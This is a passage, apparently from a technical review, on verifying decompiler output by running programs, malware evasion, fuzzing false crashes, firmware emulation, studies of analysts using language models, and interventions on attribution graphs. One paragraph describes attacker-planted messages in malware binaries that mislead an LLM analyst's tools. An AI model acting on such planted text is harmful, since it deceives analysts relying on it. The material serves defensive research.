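The `cmp` instruction subtracts 64 and keeps only a few one-bit flags that describe the result. A `jg` jumps if the zero flag is 0 and the sign and overflow flags match. The sign and overflow flags differ here, so the program continues without jumping. A `ja` jumps if the carry and zero flags are both 0, as they are here, so the unsigned check in the pseudo-code would have rejected this packet.

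The analyst can stop the program at the `call`, before the copy begins, and read the copy size from `rdx`. It matches the 20-digit number calculated from the disassembly. The lower half of the register, `edx`, is 4,294,967,295 as an unsigned number. That would be the copy size in a 32-bit build, where `memcpy` takes a four-byte length, or in a 64-bit build that filled the upper half with zeros. MITRE's *CWE-195*, the entry for this kind of error in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the same figure for −1 on systems with 32-bit integers. One of its examples has the same structure as `copy_name`, with a signed two-byte length that passes a check against 512 and then becomes a huge copy size.

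The width also matters in real software. A report in the GCVE vulnerability database describes a flaw in the image library OpenEXR, where a subtraction gave −4,092 as a 64-bit number and `memcpy` received a size just below 2⁶⁴. Reading the size at the call is therefore safer than calculating it from the pseudo-code.

This run refutes the claim that the function rejects every length above 64. It also confirms that a length field of `0xFFFFFFFF` passes the check and becomes an enormous copy size. If the analyst sent the packet through the program's ordinary network connection, the run also shows that nothing earlier in the program blocks it. If the analyst called the function directly or typed the value into `edx`, the run doesn't show whether a stranger could get such a packet to the function.

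The test also needs an input on which the two readings give different results. A length of 65 or 100,000 would fail both the signed and the unsigned check, so the run would match the incorrect pseudo-code too. The analyst found a suitable input by reading the disassembly.

### Forcing a path

Sometimes the interesting code runs only under a condition that the analyst can't easily satisfy, such as a particular date or a command from a server that no longer exists. The analyst can change a register or flag just before the branch, or patch the branch instruction so that it always takes the desired path. In a study by Votipka and colleagues, one malware analyst patched a program so that its check for debuggers always returned false.

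Forcing a branch can confirm what the code behind it does, but not that the program ever reaches that code by itself. It may also skip code that would have prepared a pointer or opened a file, leaving the program in a state it never enters normally, so later errors may be artefacts of the test. Researchers who change an internal value in a neural network must also ask whether the network would ever produce that value by itself.

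A program that checks its own bytes may also react to a patch. Changing a register in the debugger leaves the instructions alone, but the program could still detect the debugger.

### Files, network traffic and reference implementations

An analyst can also run the program with tools that log the files it opens and the packets it sends. These tools don't depend on the analyst's reading of the code, so they can expose code that is missing from both the pseudo-code and the disassembly. For example, if the program contacts a server and no known function could have done so, the analyst has missed something.

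Logs are less useful for showing why an action happened. For example, an analyst may claim that a function sends a password file to a server. A log showing that the program opened the file and then sent a packet to that server is consistent with the claim, but the packet might contain something else, and encryption usually hides its contents. To check, the analyst can put a distinctive phrase in the file, set a breakpoint on the encryption function and look for the phrase in its input.

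To check a claim that a function implements a known algorithm, an analyst can compare its output with that of a trusted implementation. One participant in the study by Votipka and colleagues suspected that some malware used the Blowfish cipher. He ran a public version and the malware on a file of zeros to see whether the outputs matched. Blowfish produces 64-bit blocks, so an accidental match is extremely unlikely. But a file of zeros tests very few different inputs, and a variant that handles the end of a file differently might still match. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the malware may use a modified cipher or the analyst may have given the public version the wrong key or byte order.

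ExeBench, a widely used benchmark of 6.56 million C functions, gives a decompiler the instructions of one function. It recompiles the decompiled code, links it into a small test program (a wrapper) that supplies example inputs, and compares the outputs with those of the original. Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran (2026) found in *ExeBench-FHD* that correct code can fail this test because the wrapper depends on information that the instructions don't contain.

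Parameter order is the clearest case of a faithful answer failing the test. On 64-bit Linux, whole numbers and addresses go into one series of registers and floating-point numbers into another, so a function that takes a floating-point number `x` and an address `out` compiles to the same instructions whichever comes first. In one test, the OpenAI model GPT 6 Sol returned `f(double *out, double x)` where the source had `f(double x, double *out)`. The answer is as faithful to the instructions as the source, and a compiled caller would work with either. But the wrapper calls the function in C, where the order matters, so the answer failed.

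Unused parameters cause similar failures. If a function takes three numbers and adds only the first and third, an optimising compiler may produce code that looks like a two-parameter addition. A decompiled function with two parameters matches that code, but the wrapper passes three arguments. Ashok and colleagues wrote a second wrapper that accepts either form and used it to rescore the same answers from GPT 6 Sol. On 153 such functions for 64-bit Intel processors, the pass rate rose from 29.4% to 63.4%.

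Other failures were real mistakes that the test made unavoidable. One function subtracted 1.5 from a number, but the compiler had stored 1.5 outside the function's code, and the benchmark supplied only that code. The model guessed 1.0. It answered correctly after Ashok and colleagues added the stored data and an example call to the input. An analyst with the whole program could have looked up the constant.

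These problems affect some kinds of function much more than others. Across 1,857 functions for 64-bit Intel processors, excluding those with unused parameters, the added information raised the pass rate only from 80.5% to 84.1%. Most of the remaining failures had other causes, so a failed test is still a reason to suspect the decompiler. But anyone who recompiles a function to compare it with the original should check the parameters and stored data before concluding that the decompiled logic is wrong.

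### "It can happen" and "it never happens"

One run can prove that a behaviour is possible. If the program deletes a file during a test, any claim that it never deletes files is false. A run without a deletion doesn't show whether the program can delete files.

A claim that a program never does something covers every input and every environment. In principle, an analyst could prove it by trying them all. For a function whose result depends only on a four-byte number, that takes about 4.3 billion runs, which is often feasible. But a program that reads a 100-byte packet has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is too many to try, even without counting variations in its clock, files and earlier packets.

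Repeated runs can support a weaker, statistical claim. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 1,000 runs without it, an analyst can be about 95% confident that *p* is below 0.3%, but only for inputs like those tested. Random testing would find the flaw in `copy_name` almost immediately, because half of all four-byte lengths have the top bit set. It would probably miss a command that the program accepts only when four bytes match a secret value, even after millions of tests.

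Malware analysts often rely on a sandbox, an isolated system that automatically runs a sample and logs its actions. Küchler and colleagues estimated that their samples executed only about 10% to 40% of their code in a sandbox. Of the code that ran at all, 98% ran within the first two minutes, so running the samples for longer added little. Some of the remaining code may be unused library functions, and the rest presumably needs a different input or environment.

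Network behaviour takes longer to appear. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which samples ran for up to an hour, and less than a quarter of the addresses they contacted appeared in the first five minutes. A more recent study of 111,747 samples recommends runs of about 3 to 5 minutes, according to a press release on EurekAlert!. That recommendation is about using machines efficiently, and a quiet five-minute run is still not evidence that a sample is harmless.

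A program's behaviour can depend as much on its environment as on its input. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues analysed 7.6 million execution traces from 5.4 million real Windows computers. The number of actions per sample varied six times as much between computers for malware as for benign programs. The Ramnit worm, for example, created many mutexes (locks that programs use to coordinate) only when it started without administrator rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7. An analyst who tested it on such a system could report the mutexes but would be wrong to call them typical of Ramnit.

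Running a program in a few environments instead of one makes a description of its usual behaviour much more reliable. Avllazagaj and colleagues found that file names collected from three computers covered 90% of a sample's executions on average. These runs still can't rule out a rare trigger.

### Malware that detects the analyst

Some malware checks for signs of analysis and hides its harmful behaviour if it finds them. On Windows, a program can call `IsDebuggerPresent` to check whether a debugger is controlling it. Other checks use the processor's clock, because stepping through code by hand takes far longer than running it.

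For *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021), Maffia, Nisi and colleagues ran more than 180,000 Windows programs, most of them malware, using a tool that detects and counters 53 evasive techniques. More than 40% of the malware samples from 2020 used at least one, up from about 30% in 2016. Anti-debugging tricks were about four times as common as checks for virtual machines (simulated computers). Many companies now run their servers on virtual machines, so malware that avoids them loses potential victims.

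Those figures are old, but *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) still states that many malware families change their behaviour when they detect a sandbox, virtual machine or debugger.

So if a program does nothing harmful under a debugger, that is particularly weak evidence that it is harmless. A harmful action under a debugger is still conclusive, since the program did perform it. Analysts can run a sample in several environments and compare the results, or disable its checks as the malware analyst above did, but a tool can disable only the checks it recognises. Finding a check doesn't prove that a program is malicious, since Maffia and colleagues found that harmless programs commonly use four of the techniques for legitimate reasons.

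### When a crash is evidence of a flaw

A crash that recurs whenever the unmodified program receives a particular input is among the strongest results a dynamic test can give. A decompiler error can't have caused it, and the repetition makes a hardware fault or an accident of timing unlikely. The crash also shows that the input can reach the code that crashes in the original program.

A crash doesn't prove that the analyst's explanation is right, because a program can damage its memory in one function and crash much later in another. If the analyst blames a length field, changing only that field to a safe value should prevent the crash, and a breakpoint at the memory copy should show the bad length.

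If the analyst patched the program first, the patch may have caused the crash. For example, an analyst might remove a length check to reach deeper code, which then crashes on a long input that the original program would have rejected. The crash shows how the deeper code behaves without the check, but it doesn't show a flaw in the original unless someone finds another way for such an input to reach that code.

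Test harnesses raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. A software library can't run by itself, so testers write a harness, a small program that turns the varied inputs into calls to the library. If the harness calls functions in the wrong order or gives a buffer the wrong size, the library may crash even though it has no flaw.

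Sheng and colleagues report that maintainers of open-source projects had received many false bug reports with plausible crash traces, where the fault was in the fuzzing harness. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes a system that found 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes. Its harnesses often called internal functions before the library was in the required state, or with invalid arguments. In *FuzzAgent* (2026), a comparison of automatic tools, 94% to 99% of crashes from three earlier systems were false, compared with 20% for a new system that investigates each crash before reporting it. Many of the new system's errors happened because it hadn't found the library's rules for valid use, which a crash trace doesn't contain.

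Sheng and colleagues propose counting a crash only if a harness that uses the library's public functions, and follows their rules, can reproduce it at the same place. A crash that needs direct access to an internal function fails this test, because the public functions may block the input that causes it. Their system submitted 42 bug reports, of which developers had fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected two as false.

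A faulty harness can also hide bugs. Sheng and colleagues audited 586 harnesses already in use and found 53 faults, 45 of which the maintainers confirmed. Repairing them revealed two bugs in the libraries, one of which had been in OpenSSL's code for the DES cipher for more than 25 years.

### Firmware and emulators

Firmware, the software built into devices such as cameras and sensors, is often hard to run because it expects specific hardware at specific addresses. One participant told Votipka and colleagues that he had relied on a disassembler for a cheap camera's firmware because setting up an emulator, a program that imitates the device, would take too long.

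*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Emulation-Based Dynamic Analysis Research* (2026) tested how well existing tools handle firmware for ARM Cortex-M, a common family of small processors. Li, Wang and colleagues could fuzz only 1,580 of 4,571 samples with any of the tools. Fuzzing reached about 10% of the code on average.

Many of the runs crashed, so Li, Wang and colleagues examined a random 100 of the crashed runs that had covered at least a tenth of the code. A diagnostic tool suggested causes for 98 of the crashes, and manual analysis showed that all 98 came from emulation errors, not firmware flaws.

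Timing caused some of these errors. A device sends an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause and run a function, only after the firmware has set up the device. The emulators could send it earlier, so the function used an uninitialized pointer. In other cases, the emulator supplied a value that the real device would never return. One sample skipped the code that should have prepared a pointer and crashed when it later used that pointer. The diagnostic tool traced the bad pointer to the place where the firmware cleared its memory, but missed the point where the sample skipped the preparation code.

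These crashes reproduce every time because the emulation error is the same on each run. A repeatable crash is therefore good evidence of a flaw only when the environment is also right. *FirmReBugger* (2026) defines a false crash as one that comes from an emulated state that can't occur on real hardware. It notes that such crashes can still reveal assumptions about the hardware that might fail if someone moves the firmware to another device.

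Emulators can also execute individual instructions incorrectly. In *Automatically Locating ARM Instructions Deviation between Real Devices and CPU Emulators*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran about 2.8 million instruction encodings on four ARM devices and on the widely used emulator QEMU. The results differed for 155,642 encodings (5.6%), which covered nearly half of the kinds of instruction. Some differences were QEMU bugs, including one in a common instruction for writing to memory, and the developers fixed the four bugs that Jiang and colleagues reported. Many other differences involved encodings whose behaviour ARM's manual leaves undefined, so the device and the emulator could both be following the manual.

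Ordinary compilers should rarely produce undefined encodings, so these differences are unlikely to affect most programs. Malware authors can include such encodings deliberately to detect an emulator. If a claim depends on one of these instructions, or on the exact behaviour of a connected device, the analyst needs to repeat the run on the real hardware.

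## What analysts check in practice, with and without language models

Decompiling even a small program produces more pseudo-code than anyone could compare with the instructions or test in a debugger, so analysts have to choose which claims to check. Votipka and colleagues give the most detailed account of how experienced analysts choose, and their participants supplied several of the examples of testing a running program.

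Eleven of the 16 participants looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both. All had at least three years of experience. Each picked a program they had recently worked on, reopened the tools they had used and repeated the steps on a shared screen, while an interviewer with six years of experience in the field asked about each decision. Three couldn't show confidential work, so they used practice programs. The sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, but the original projects had taken between several hours and several weeks, so the participants may have left out checks they had forgotten.

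Most of them worked in the same order. They began with an overview to find the parts of the program that deserved attention. Fifteen did this by listing the text in the file and the system functions the program calls. They then scanned the chosen functions for familiar patterns, such as a constant from a known algorithm, and guessed what the code did. Finally, they tested specific guesses, which Votipka and colleagues call focused experimentation, and went back to scanning with the results.

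| What participants did to test a guess | Number out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Ran the program under chosen conditions | 13 |
| Used a debugger | 12 |
| Read a piece of code line by line | 9 |
| Rewrote a piece of code and compared its output with the program's | 8 |
| Logged files or network traffic | 8 |
| Patched the program to force a path | 5 |
| Compared the program with a public implementation | 5 |

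These counts are minimums, because they include only what each person mentioned or showed.

The participant who suspected that some malware used the Blowfish cipher went through the whole sequence. He recognised the algorithm while reading, found an open-source version and compared its structure with the malware's function. Finally, he compared their outputs to see "whether it's real Blowfish or if it's been modified". Comparing outputs could expose a small change he had missed, because it didn't rely on his reading of the code as the structural comparison did.

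The participants mostly read code during the first two phases and mostly ran the program in the third. By the time they tested anything on the running program, they had already decided from reading which functions mattered and what to ask about them. The effort of switching tools also affected whether they read code or ran it. Fourteen had to copy addresses and values by hand between the two sets of tools, and one avoided switching because it seemed "a little daunting". Those who read line by line instead of running the program did so only for passages of at most 50 lines.

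### When analysts doubt the decompiler

Nine participants used decompilers to make code easier to read. Five said they weighed the convenience of an approximate view against its errors and switched to a more exact one when they suspected a mistake.

One vulnerability researcher spent most of his time in Hex-Rays, though some of his friends thought this was unwise because pseudo-code can be wrong and disassembly can't. He accepted the general point but said "Hex-Rays is only wrong in specific ways." For example, he had often seen an apparent infinite loop and concluded that the decompiler was wrong, since programmers rarely write anything so odd.

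Some evidence supports his view. Zou and colleagues found that a single rule in Ghidra can cause errors in many functions, and an analyst who knows about such a rule can check the code it affects. But Yang and Nagy's tests exposed errors that ordinary use had not revealed, and an analyst's list of the ways a decompiler fails can include only failures that somebody has noticed.

An infinite loop is also easy to notice because it looks wrong. But the incorrect pseudo-code for the invented `copy_name` function looks carefully written, so an analyst who opens the disassembly only when code looks odd wouldn't open it here. A list of commands with one entry missing also looks normal.

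Selective checking is also weak when the analyst concludes that there is no flaw. One participant checked whether a function could finish without writing to a variable that the program read later. He followed the four routes through the function. Two wrote to the variable, and the other two returned −1, which made the program exit before the read, so he concluded that the flaw didn't exist.

That reasoning was sound for the code he was reading, but if the tool had missed a fifth route, he would have had no reason to look again. An analyst who wrongly suspects a flaw will probably find out when the attempt to trigger it fails, but wrongly dismissing one produces no such signal.

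Experienced analysts also leave a lot of code unread. In *RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022), 39 novices and 33 experts spent 272 hours studying unfamiliar programs on a website that blurred everything except one block of instructions at a time. The experts visited fewer blocks than the novices and, on average, dismissed 22% of those blocks after less than two seconds each. They had only disassembly, with no decompiler or debugger, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have handled errors in pseudo-code. It does suggest that part of their skill is deciding quickly what to ignore, and a reconstruction error can lead an analyst to ignore the wrong code before any testing begins.

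### Imprecise help and wrong names

People can make good use of information they know is imprecise. Matzen, Leger and Reedy, in *Effects of Precise and Imprecise Value-Set Analysis (VSA) Information* (2021), gave 20 employees of Sandia National Laboratories 24 short pieces of C written to resemble decompiled code. The participants had to decide whether each piece would always, sometimes or never print sensitive data. For a third of the problems, they had a precise list of the values each variable could hold. For another third, the list contained all the true values and some impossible ones, and was never enough to determine the answer. They had no list for the rest.

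Participants were slightly more accurate with the imprecise lists than with no list, although Matzen and colleagues had expected the lists to be useless or harmful. Participants also took longer with the imprecise lists than in either of the other conditions, and the researchers think the extra time explains the improvement. The evidence for the improvement is fairly weak (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test), but the lists did no obvious harm.

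An imprecise list that puts both "public" and "sensitive" beside a variable shows that the question is still open, and it never leaves out the right answer. But a decompiler that can't determine whether a number is signed usually picks one type and prints it without marking it as a guess.

Matzen and colleagues also found that careful reading isn't very reliable. Without a list, participants got about 40% of the harder problems wrong, although the code was accurate and only a few lines long. They could not run the code.

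*A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025) shows the danger of a confident error more clearly. The researchers gave 40 people, mostly students, four functions decompiled with Hex-Rays. For each function, a participant saw either the ordinary output or a version with names and types from DIRTY, a machine-learning tool. Participants preferred the generated names, but the researchers found no significant difference in how accurately or quickly they answered questions about the code.

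DIRTY's names misled many participants on one question, which asked them to match a function's three arguments to their purposes. The function visits every item in a tree and calls another function on each. Its arguments are the tree, the function to call and some extra data. DIRTY had swapped the labels on the last two, so the extra data had the name `cmp` and a function type. Almost everyone who saw the plain output answered correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version were wrong.

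According to their explanations, participants who answered correctly had looked at how the code used the arguments, where one line plainly called the argument named `e` as a function. Those who answered incorrectly had mostly relied on the names. Across all the questions, participants who answered incorrectly rated DIRTY's suggested types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did.

On another question, DIRTY named a variable `ret` although the function never returned it, and chose a type with a slightly wrong layout. Participants who answered correctly with DIRTY's version took about three and a half minutes longer than those with the plain output. Yang and colleagues suspect that the misleading name and type made them read more carefully.

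In the tree example, the evidence against the wrong names was on the same screen as the names. A wrong sign in `copy_name` is harder to catch because the pseudo-code is consistent with itself, so reading more of it would only make the mistake look correct. The analyst has to open the disassembly or run the program, but nothing on the screen shows that this is necessary.

### Analysts working with a language model

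Many analysts now ask a language model to explain decompiled code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) surveyed 153 people who had used models for reverse engineering. They found that 59% mainly gave the model decompiled code, while 28% gave it machine code. An error in the decompiled code can therefore pass into the model's explanation, and the model may add its own.

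Basque and colleagues then ran an experiment with 24 novices, who averaged two years of experience, and 24 experts, who averaged six. Everyone analysed two programs of a little over 400 lines each in IDA, which showed both disassembly and pseudo-code. For one program, chosen at random, they could also ask a language model to summarise a function, suggest names, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions. Afterwards, they explained in writing how someone could use the program to read a protected file, and two graders scored each explanation from 0 to 8.

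The researchers calculated a rate of understanding by dividing each score by the minutes spent. Novices nearly doubled their rate when they had a model, which made it statistically indistinguishable from the experts' rate. The experts' rate barely changed with a model. They finished standard algorithms such as Base64 decoding faster, but spent longer on two functions with custom logic.

The models were good at recognising known algorithms. On 13 functions that implemented them, the models' suggested names were right 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. On 37 other functions, the models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

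Participants who named more things by hand tended to understand the program better, but the number of names a model inserted was not associated with understanding. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to a view of what the code does. Alternatively, participants who already understood the program may have found it easier to name things.

Twenty of the 96 written explanations contained at least one false statement about the program. Ten came from people who had used a model and ten from people who hadn't, so the models didn't make false statements more common overall. But three people reported a buffer overflow that didn't exist after a model suggested it, and each of them spent more than three times the average time on the function concerned.

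Participants who used the vulnerability feature more also tended to score lower. This is weaker evidence of harm, because participants used the feature only 34 times in total and those who were already stuck may have used it more.

Basque and colleagues did not allow participants to run the programs or use a debugger, and they excluded one person who did. Most of Votipka's participants relied on that kind of check. With a debugger, the three people could have stopped at the suspicious copy and compared its size with the buffer's. The harm might therefore be smaller in ordinary work, if people who trust a model's suggestion still test it.

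The participants also used models from 2024 and earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models are much better at analysing programs, so experts might gain more from them now. Better models will probably make fewer false suggestions, but those may be harder to dismiss because they are rare and well argued.

### Rebuilding source code, then checking the binary

In April 2026, Anthropic described a procedure in which a model does most of the analysis (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The researchers start with a closed-source program whose developer has stripped out the names. Claude Mythos Preview writes plausible source code for it. The researchers then give the model both the reconstructed source and the original binary and ask it to find vulnerabilities. In the prompt, they describe the source as a best effort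 and tell the model to "validate against the original binary where appropriate". They repeat this many times across the program.

The model forms a guess from the easier-to-read version and then tests it against the original, much as the analysts in Votipka's study did. The instruction lets the model judge when a check is appropriate. The Hex-Rays user similarly decided for himself when to doubt his decompiler.

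Another case from the same work shows why analysts check the binary even when the source is genuine. The model found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker write past the end of a buffer. From the source, the researchers might have expected a stack canary to block an attack. A canary is a value the compiler places beside a buffer so the program can detect an overflow. But with FreeBSD's settings, the compiler adds canaries only to functions that contain character arrays, and this buffer was an array of integers. So the compiled function had no canary, and the model's attack worked.

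Working attacks are the best evidence that the procedure produces true findings, because an attack based on a reconstruction error would fail against the original program. Carlini and colleagues report that the procedure uncovered flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including firmware flaws that let them take full control of smartphones.

Outsiders could not check those results when Anthropic published them, because the vendors hadn't yet fixed the flaws. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic hashes of two of the reports. The hashes let readers confirm later that the reports existed in April and that nobody has altered them since, but they don't show that the reports are correct.

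Their other figures provide little evidence about closed-source programs. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them, but the researchers don't separate reports based on reconstructed source from the rest. When the researchers tested the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, they sent 112 bugs to the developers of the Firefox browser, and all proved real. But Firefox is open source, so the testers could use AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors while a program runs but normally requires recompiling it from source. For a closed program, testers usually have to rely on cruder signs, such as a crash.

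To measure how well the validation step works, researchers would need to know how many suspected flaws the model rejected after looking at the binary, and how many false ones it kept. Comparing these results with runs that lacked the instruction would also help, because the model might check the binary without being told to, or ignore it even when told. Carlini and colleagues give none of these figures for this procedure. They show that the procedure can find real flaws in closed programs, but not how much the instruction contributes.

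Validation of this kind can also reject a flaw that appears in the reconstructed source but not in the binary, but it can miss a flaw that the reconstruction silently repairs, because the model may flag nothing to check. This is a real risk with a model that writes plausible code, since such code would normally include a length check that the original program lacks.

The benchmark in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* includes 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities, to test whether each flaw survives decompilation. For every function, the software generates many varied inputs, runs both the original and the decompiled version on them, and compares crashes, hangs and the state each version leaves behind. A fixed set of tests written for normal use could easily miss the one input on which a vulnerable function and a repaired one differ.

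Researchers could also test the whole reconstruction before anyone searches it for flaws. Some methods Abusabha and Hwang review put decompiled functions back into the original source project and run its tests, which requires the source. *Decaf* (2026), on neural decompilation, uses ordinary tests but also a stricter check of whether the reconstructed function recompiles to exactly the same bytes as the original. A match on the instructions and the data they use would rule out a silently repaired flaw in that function for every input. But an analyst would need to find the same compiler and settings, and a mismatch proves little, because small harmless differences in the source can change the bytes.

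A model that does consult the binary usually does so through tools. It may read a disassembly listing, a decompiler's output and a list of the text in the file, and find that all of them support its guess. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, warns that these views aren't necessarily independent evidence, because they come from the same file, and in malware the attacker controls what is in it. A misleading message planted in the program can appear in the text list, the decompiled code and a tool's report, and look like three separate confirmations. The model would learn more by running the program and watching what the suspicious code does.

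## Testing an attribution-graph claim in the original model

An analyst can settle many doubts about pseudo-code by running the program, or by changing a register partway through and watching what happens. Interpretability researchers do something similar with a neural network, called an intervention. They run the original model, change one of its internal values and check whether the later layers and the output respond as the attribution graph implies.

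A single sentence read from an attribution graph contains several claims. For example, a researcher might report that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" by way of "Texas". Someone chose the label "Texas" after looking at the texts on which certain features are active. Treating those features as one step is also a choice. The arrows describe the local replacement model and may not hold for the original model. An intervention tests all of these claims at once, so it helps to know how each can fail.

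### Feature labels

Features are easiest to label in a network's early and late layers. Many early features are active on one particular word, and many late features promote one particular word as the next token. To label the more abstract features in the middle layers, Ameisen and colleagues may also look at which other features each one is connected to.

Addition shows how a label can go wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied which features of Claude 3.5 Haiku are active on the "=" in prompts like "calc: 36+59=". From example texts alone, they took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", because of what followed it in those texts. Plots of where each feature is active, covering all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, gave a different answer. The feature was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The two labels agree on some problems and disagree on others:

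| Problem | If the label were "sum ends in 5" | If the label is "6 plus 9" |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 = 95 | active | active |
| 46 + 29 = 75 | active | active |
| 37 + 58 = 95 | active | inactive |
| 31 + 64 = 95 | active | inactive |

The correct label describes one entry in an addition table that the model has memorised. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has features for sums ending in 5, and the 6-plus-9 feature feeds into them.

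The model needs this extra step because no feature that takes its input directly from the two numbers can be active on exactly the sums that equal 5. Before the threshold applies, such a feature's input is $g$ of the first number plus $h$ of the second, so it is $g(1)+h(4)$ on 1+4 and $g(2)+h(3)$ on 2+3. These two inputs have the same total as the inputs on 1+3 and 2+4. So if the feature is above its threshold on both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be above it on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which equals 5.

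This kind of check works for few subjects because it requires a plot that covers every possible input. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a researcher who confuses two kinds of refusal feature cannot find the mistake this way.

Trying a feature on a few more prompts takes less work. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, automated this check for Gemma 2, a small open model from Google with 2 billion parameters. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was active only on the word "is", at a strength of 3.6, and looked like a detector for that word. On related prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", most strongly, at about 63, on the "the" just before "capital city". The feature promotes the word "capital", so its role in an explanation of how the model names a capital is very different from that of a detector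 for "is".

### Supernodes

Several features often represent the same concept, so researchers group them. Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which a model should complete with "DAG", and found three features active on "Digital". Each responds to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three promote the same later features, so the researchers grouped them into one supernode.

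Supernodes, the groups of features in an attribution graph, are specific to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a general "say *during*" feature by writing twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A "say *during*" supernode would therefore have different members from prompt to prompt, so a result about it on one prompt may not hold on another.

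A supernode can also include features that fit only loosely. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, one supernode contained a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the player's name. Ameisen and colleagues kept it because it shared a role relevant to the prompt. That may be reasonable, but intervening on the whole supernode can't show whether this feature contributed anything.

Two very different groupings of features can pass the same test. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2, a person grouped 21 features into five supernodes, while the automated method that Birardi and Paulo used grouped 458 features into eight. They tried to use each grouping to change the model's answer from the capital of each of the other 49 states to Austin. The automated grouping succeeded for 40 states and the human one for 38. Success shows that a supernode contains enough of the right features, but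 it is weak evidence that the boundaries between supernodes are right.

### Edges

An edge's strength is the activation of the source feature times a weight, as in the formula for the local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the weight from the transcoder and the recorded attention patterns:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}\left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top}J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

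Here $s$ is the source feature, at layer $\ell_s$, and $t$ is the target, at layer $\ell_t$. For each layer from $\ell_s$ to $\ell_t - 1$, the calculation takes the vector that the source adds to that layer's MLP output. The matrix $J$ maps this vector through the residual stream and the frozen attention to the target's layer and token position. The last factor measures how closely the result matches the pattern that activates the target. The weight is the sum of these contributions over the layers.

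Only the attention patterns and normalisation factors in an edge's weight vary between prompts. But each edge describes only direct influence. If A affects C through B, the graph shows an edge from A to B and another from B to C, and the researcher infers A's indirect effect on C by following both.

An attribution graph can mislead by missing an edge. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in French, a crucial interaction between the "antonym" and "large" features seemed to work by changing where the model directs its attention. The graph can't show this because it treats attention as fixed.

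A graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

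An attribution graph can show a path that exists only in the replacement model. The edges from A to B and from B to C can both be correct for the replacement model even though A affects C some other way in the original model, or not at all. Interventions are mainly useful for finding this kind of error.

### How an intervention works

According to the graph for the acronym prompt, for example, features for "Analytics" promote features for saying an A in the second position, which promote "say DA_", which in turn promotes "say DAG" and the output. "Digital" has its own path through "say D_". Reducing the "Analytics" supernode should therefore weaken the A features, "say DA_" and the output, and leave "say D_" mostly unchanged. The researcher should fix the labels and groups before measuring anything, as Lindsey and colleagues did, because it is easy to regroup features afterward until the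 results look right.

The tester must next choose a new activation for the features. Ameisen and colleagues usually multiply the original activation by −1 or a more negative number instead of setting it to zero. They found that setting it to zero often changes the output too little, probably because the features capture only part of the original model's mechanism. The strength needed also varies. Reversing the supernode for an A in the second position had only a minor effect on the output, partly because that supernode has a single feature, whereas "say D_" has six. The effect was visible at −5 times the original activation.

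Setting features to negative values can put the original model in a state it never reaches by itself, just as forcing a branch in a debugger can for a program. JumpReLU never produces a negative activation, so no prompt could give the features these values.

The researcher then chooses the layers in which to make the change. A cross-layer feature contributes to the MLP outputs of many layers, and changing its contribution to only one would remove only part of an edge. So the change covers a range of layers. For each layer $\ell$ in the range, the new MLP output is the recorded one plus the change in the feature's contribution:

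$$\tilde{y}^{\ell}=y^{\ell}+(a'-a)\,W_{dec}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$$

Here $a$ is the original activation and $a'$ is the new one. If the researcher changes a feature's activation from 4 to −4, the intervention subtracts eight times the feature's contribution vector at each layer in the range.

Constrained patching holds all these outputs fixed at the calculated values so that the change isn't counted twice. For example, a feature at layer 1 may contribute to layers 2 and 3, and the change at layer 2 may also alter what the original model computes at layer 3. If the layer 3 output weren't fixed, adding the feature's own change there would count that effect again.

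The attention patterns also keep their values from the ordinary run. This matches the test to the graph, which used the same patterns, but removes any effect the change would have had through attention.

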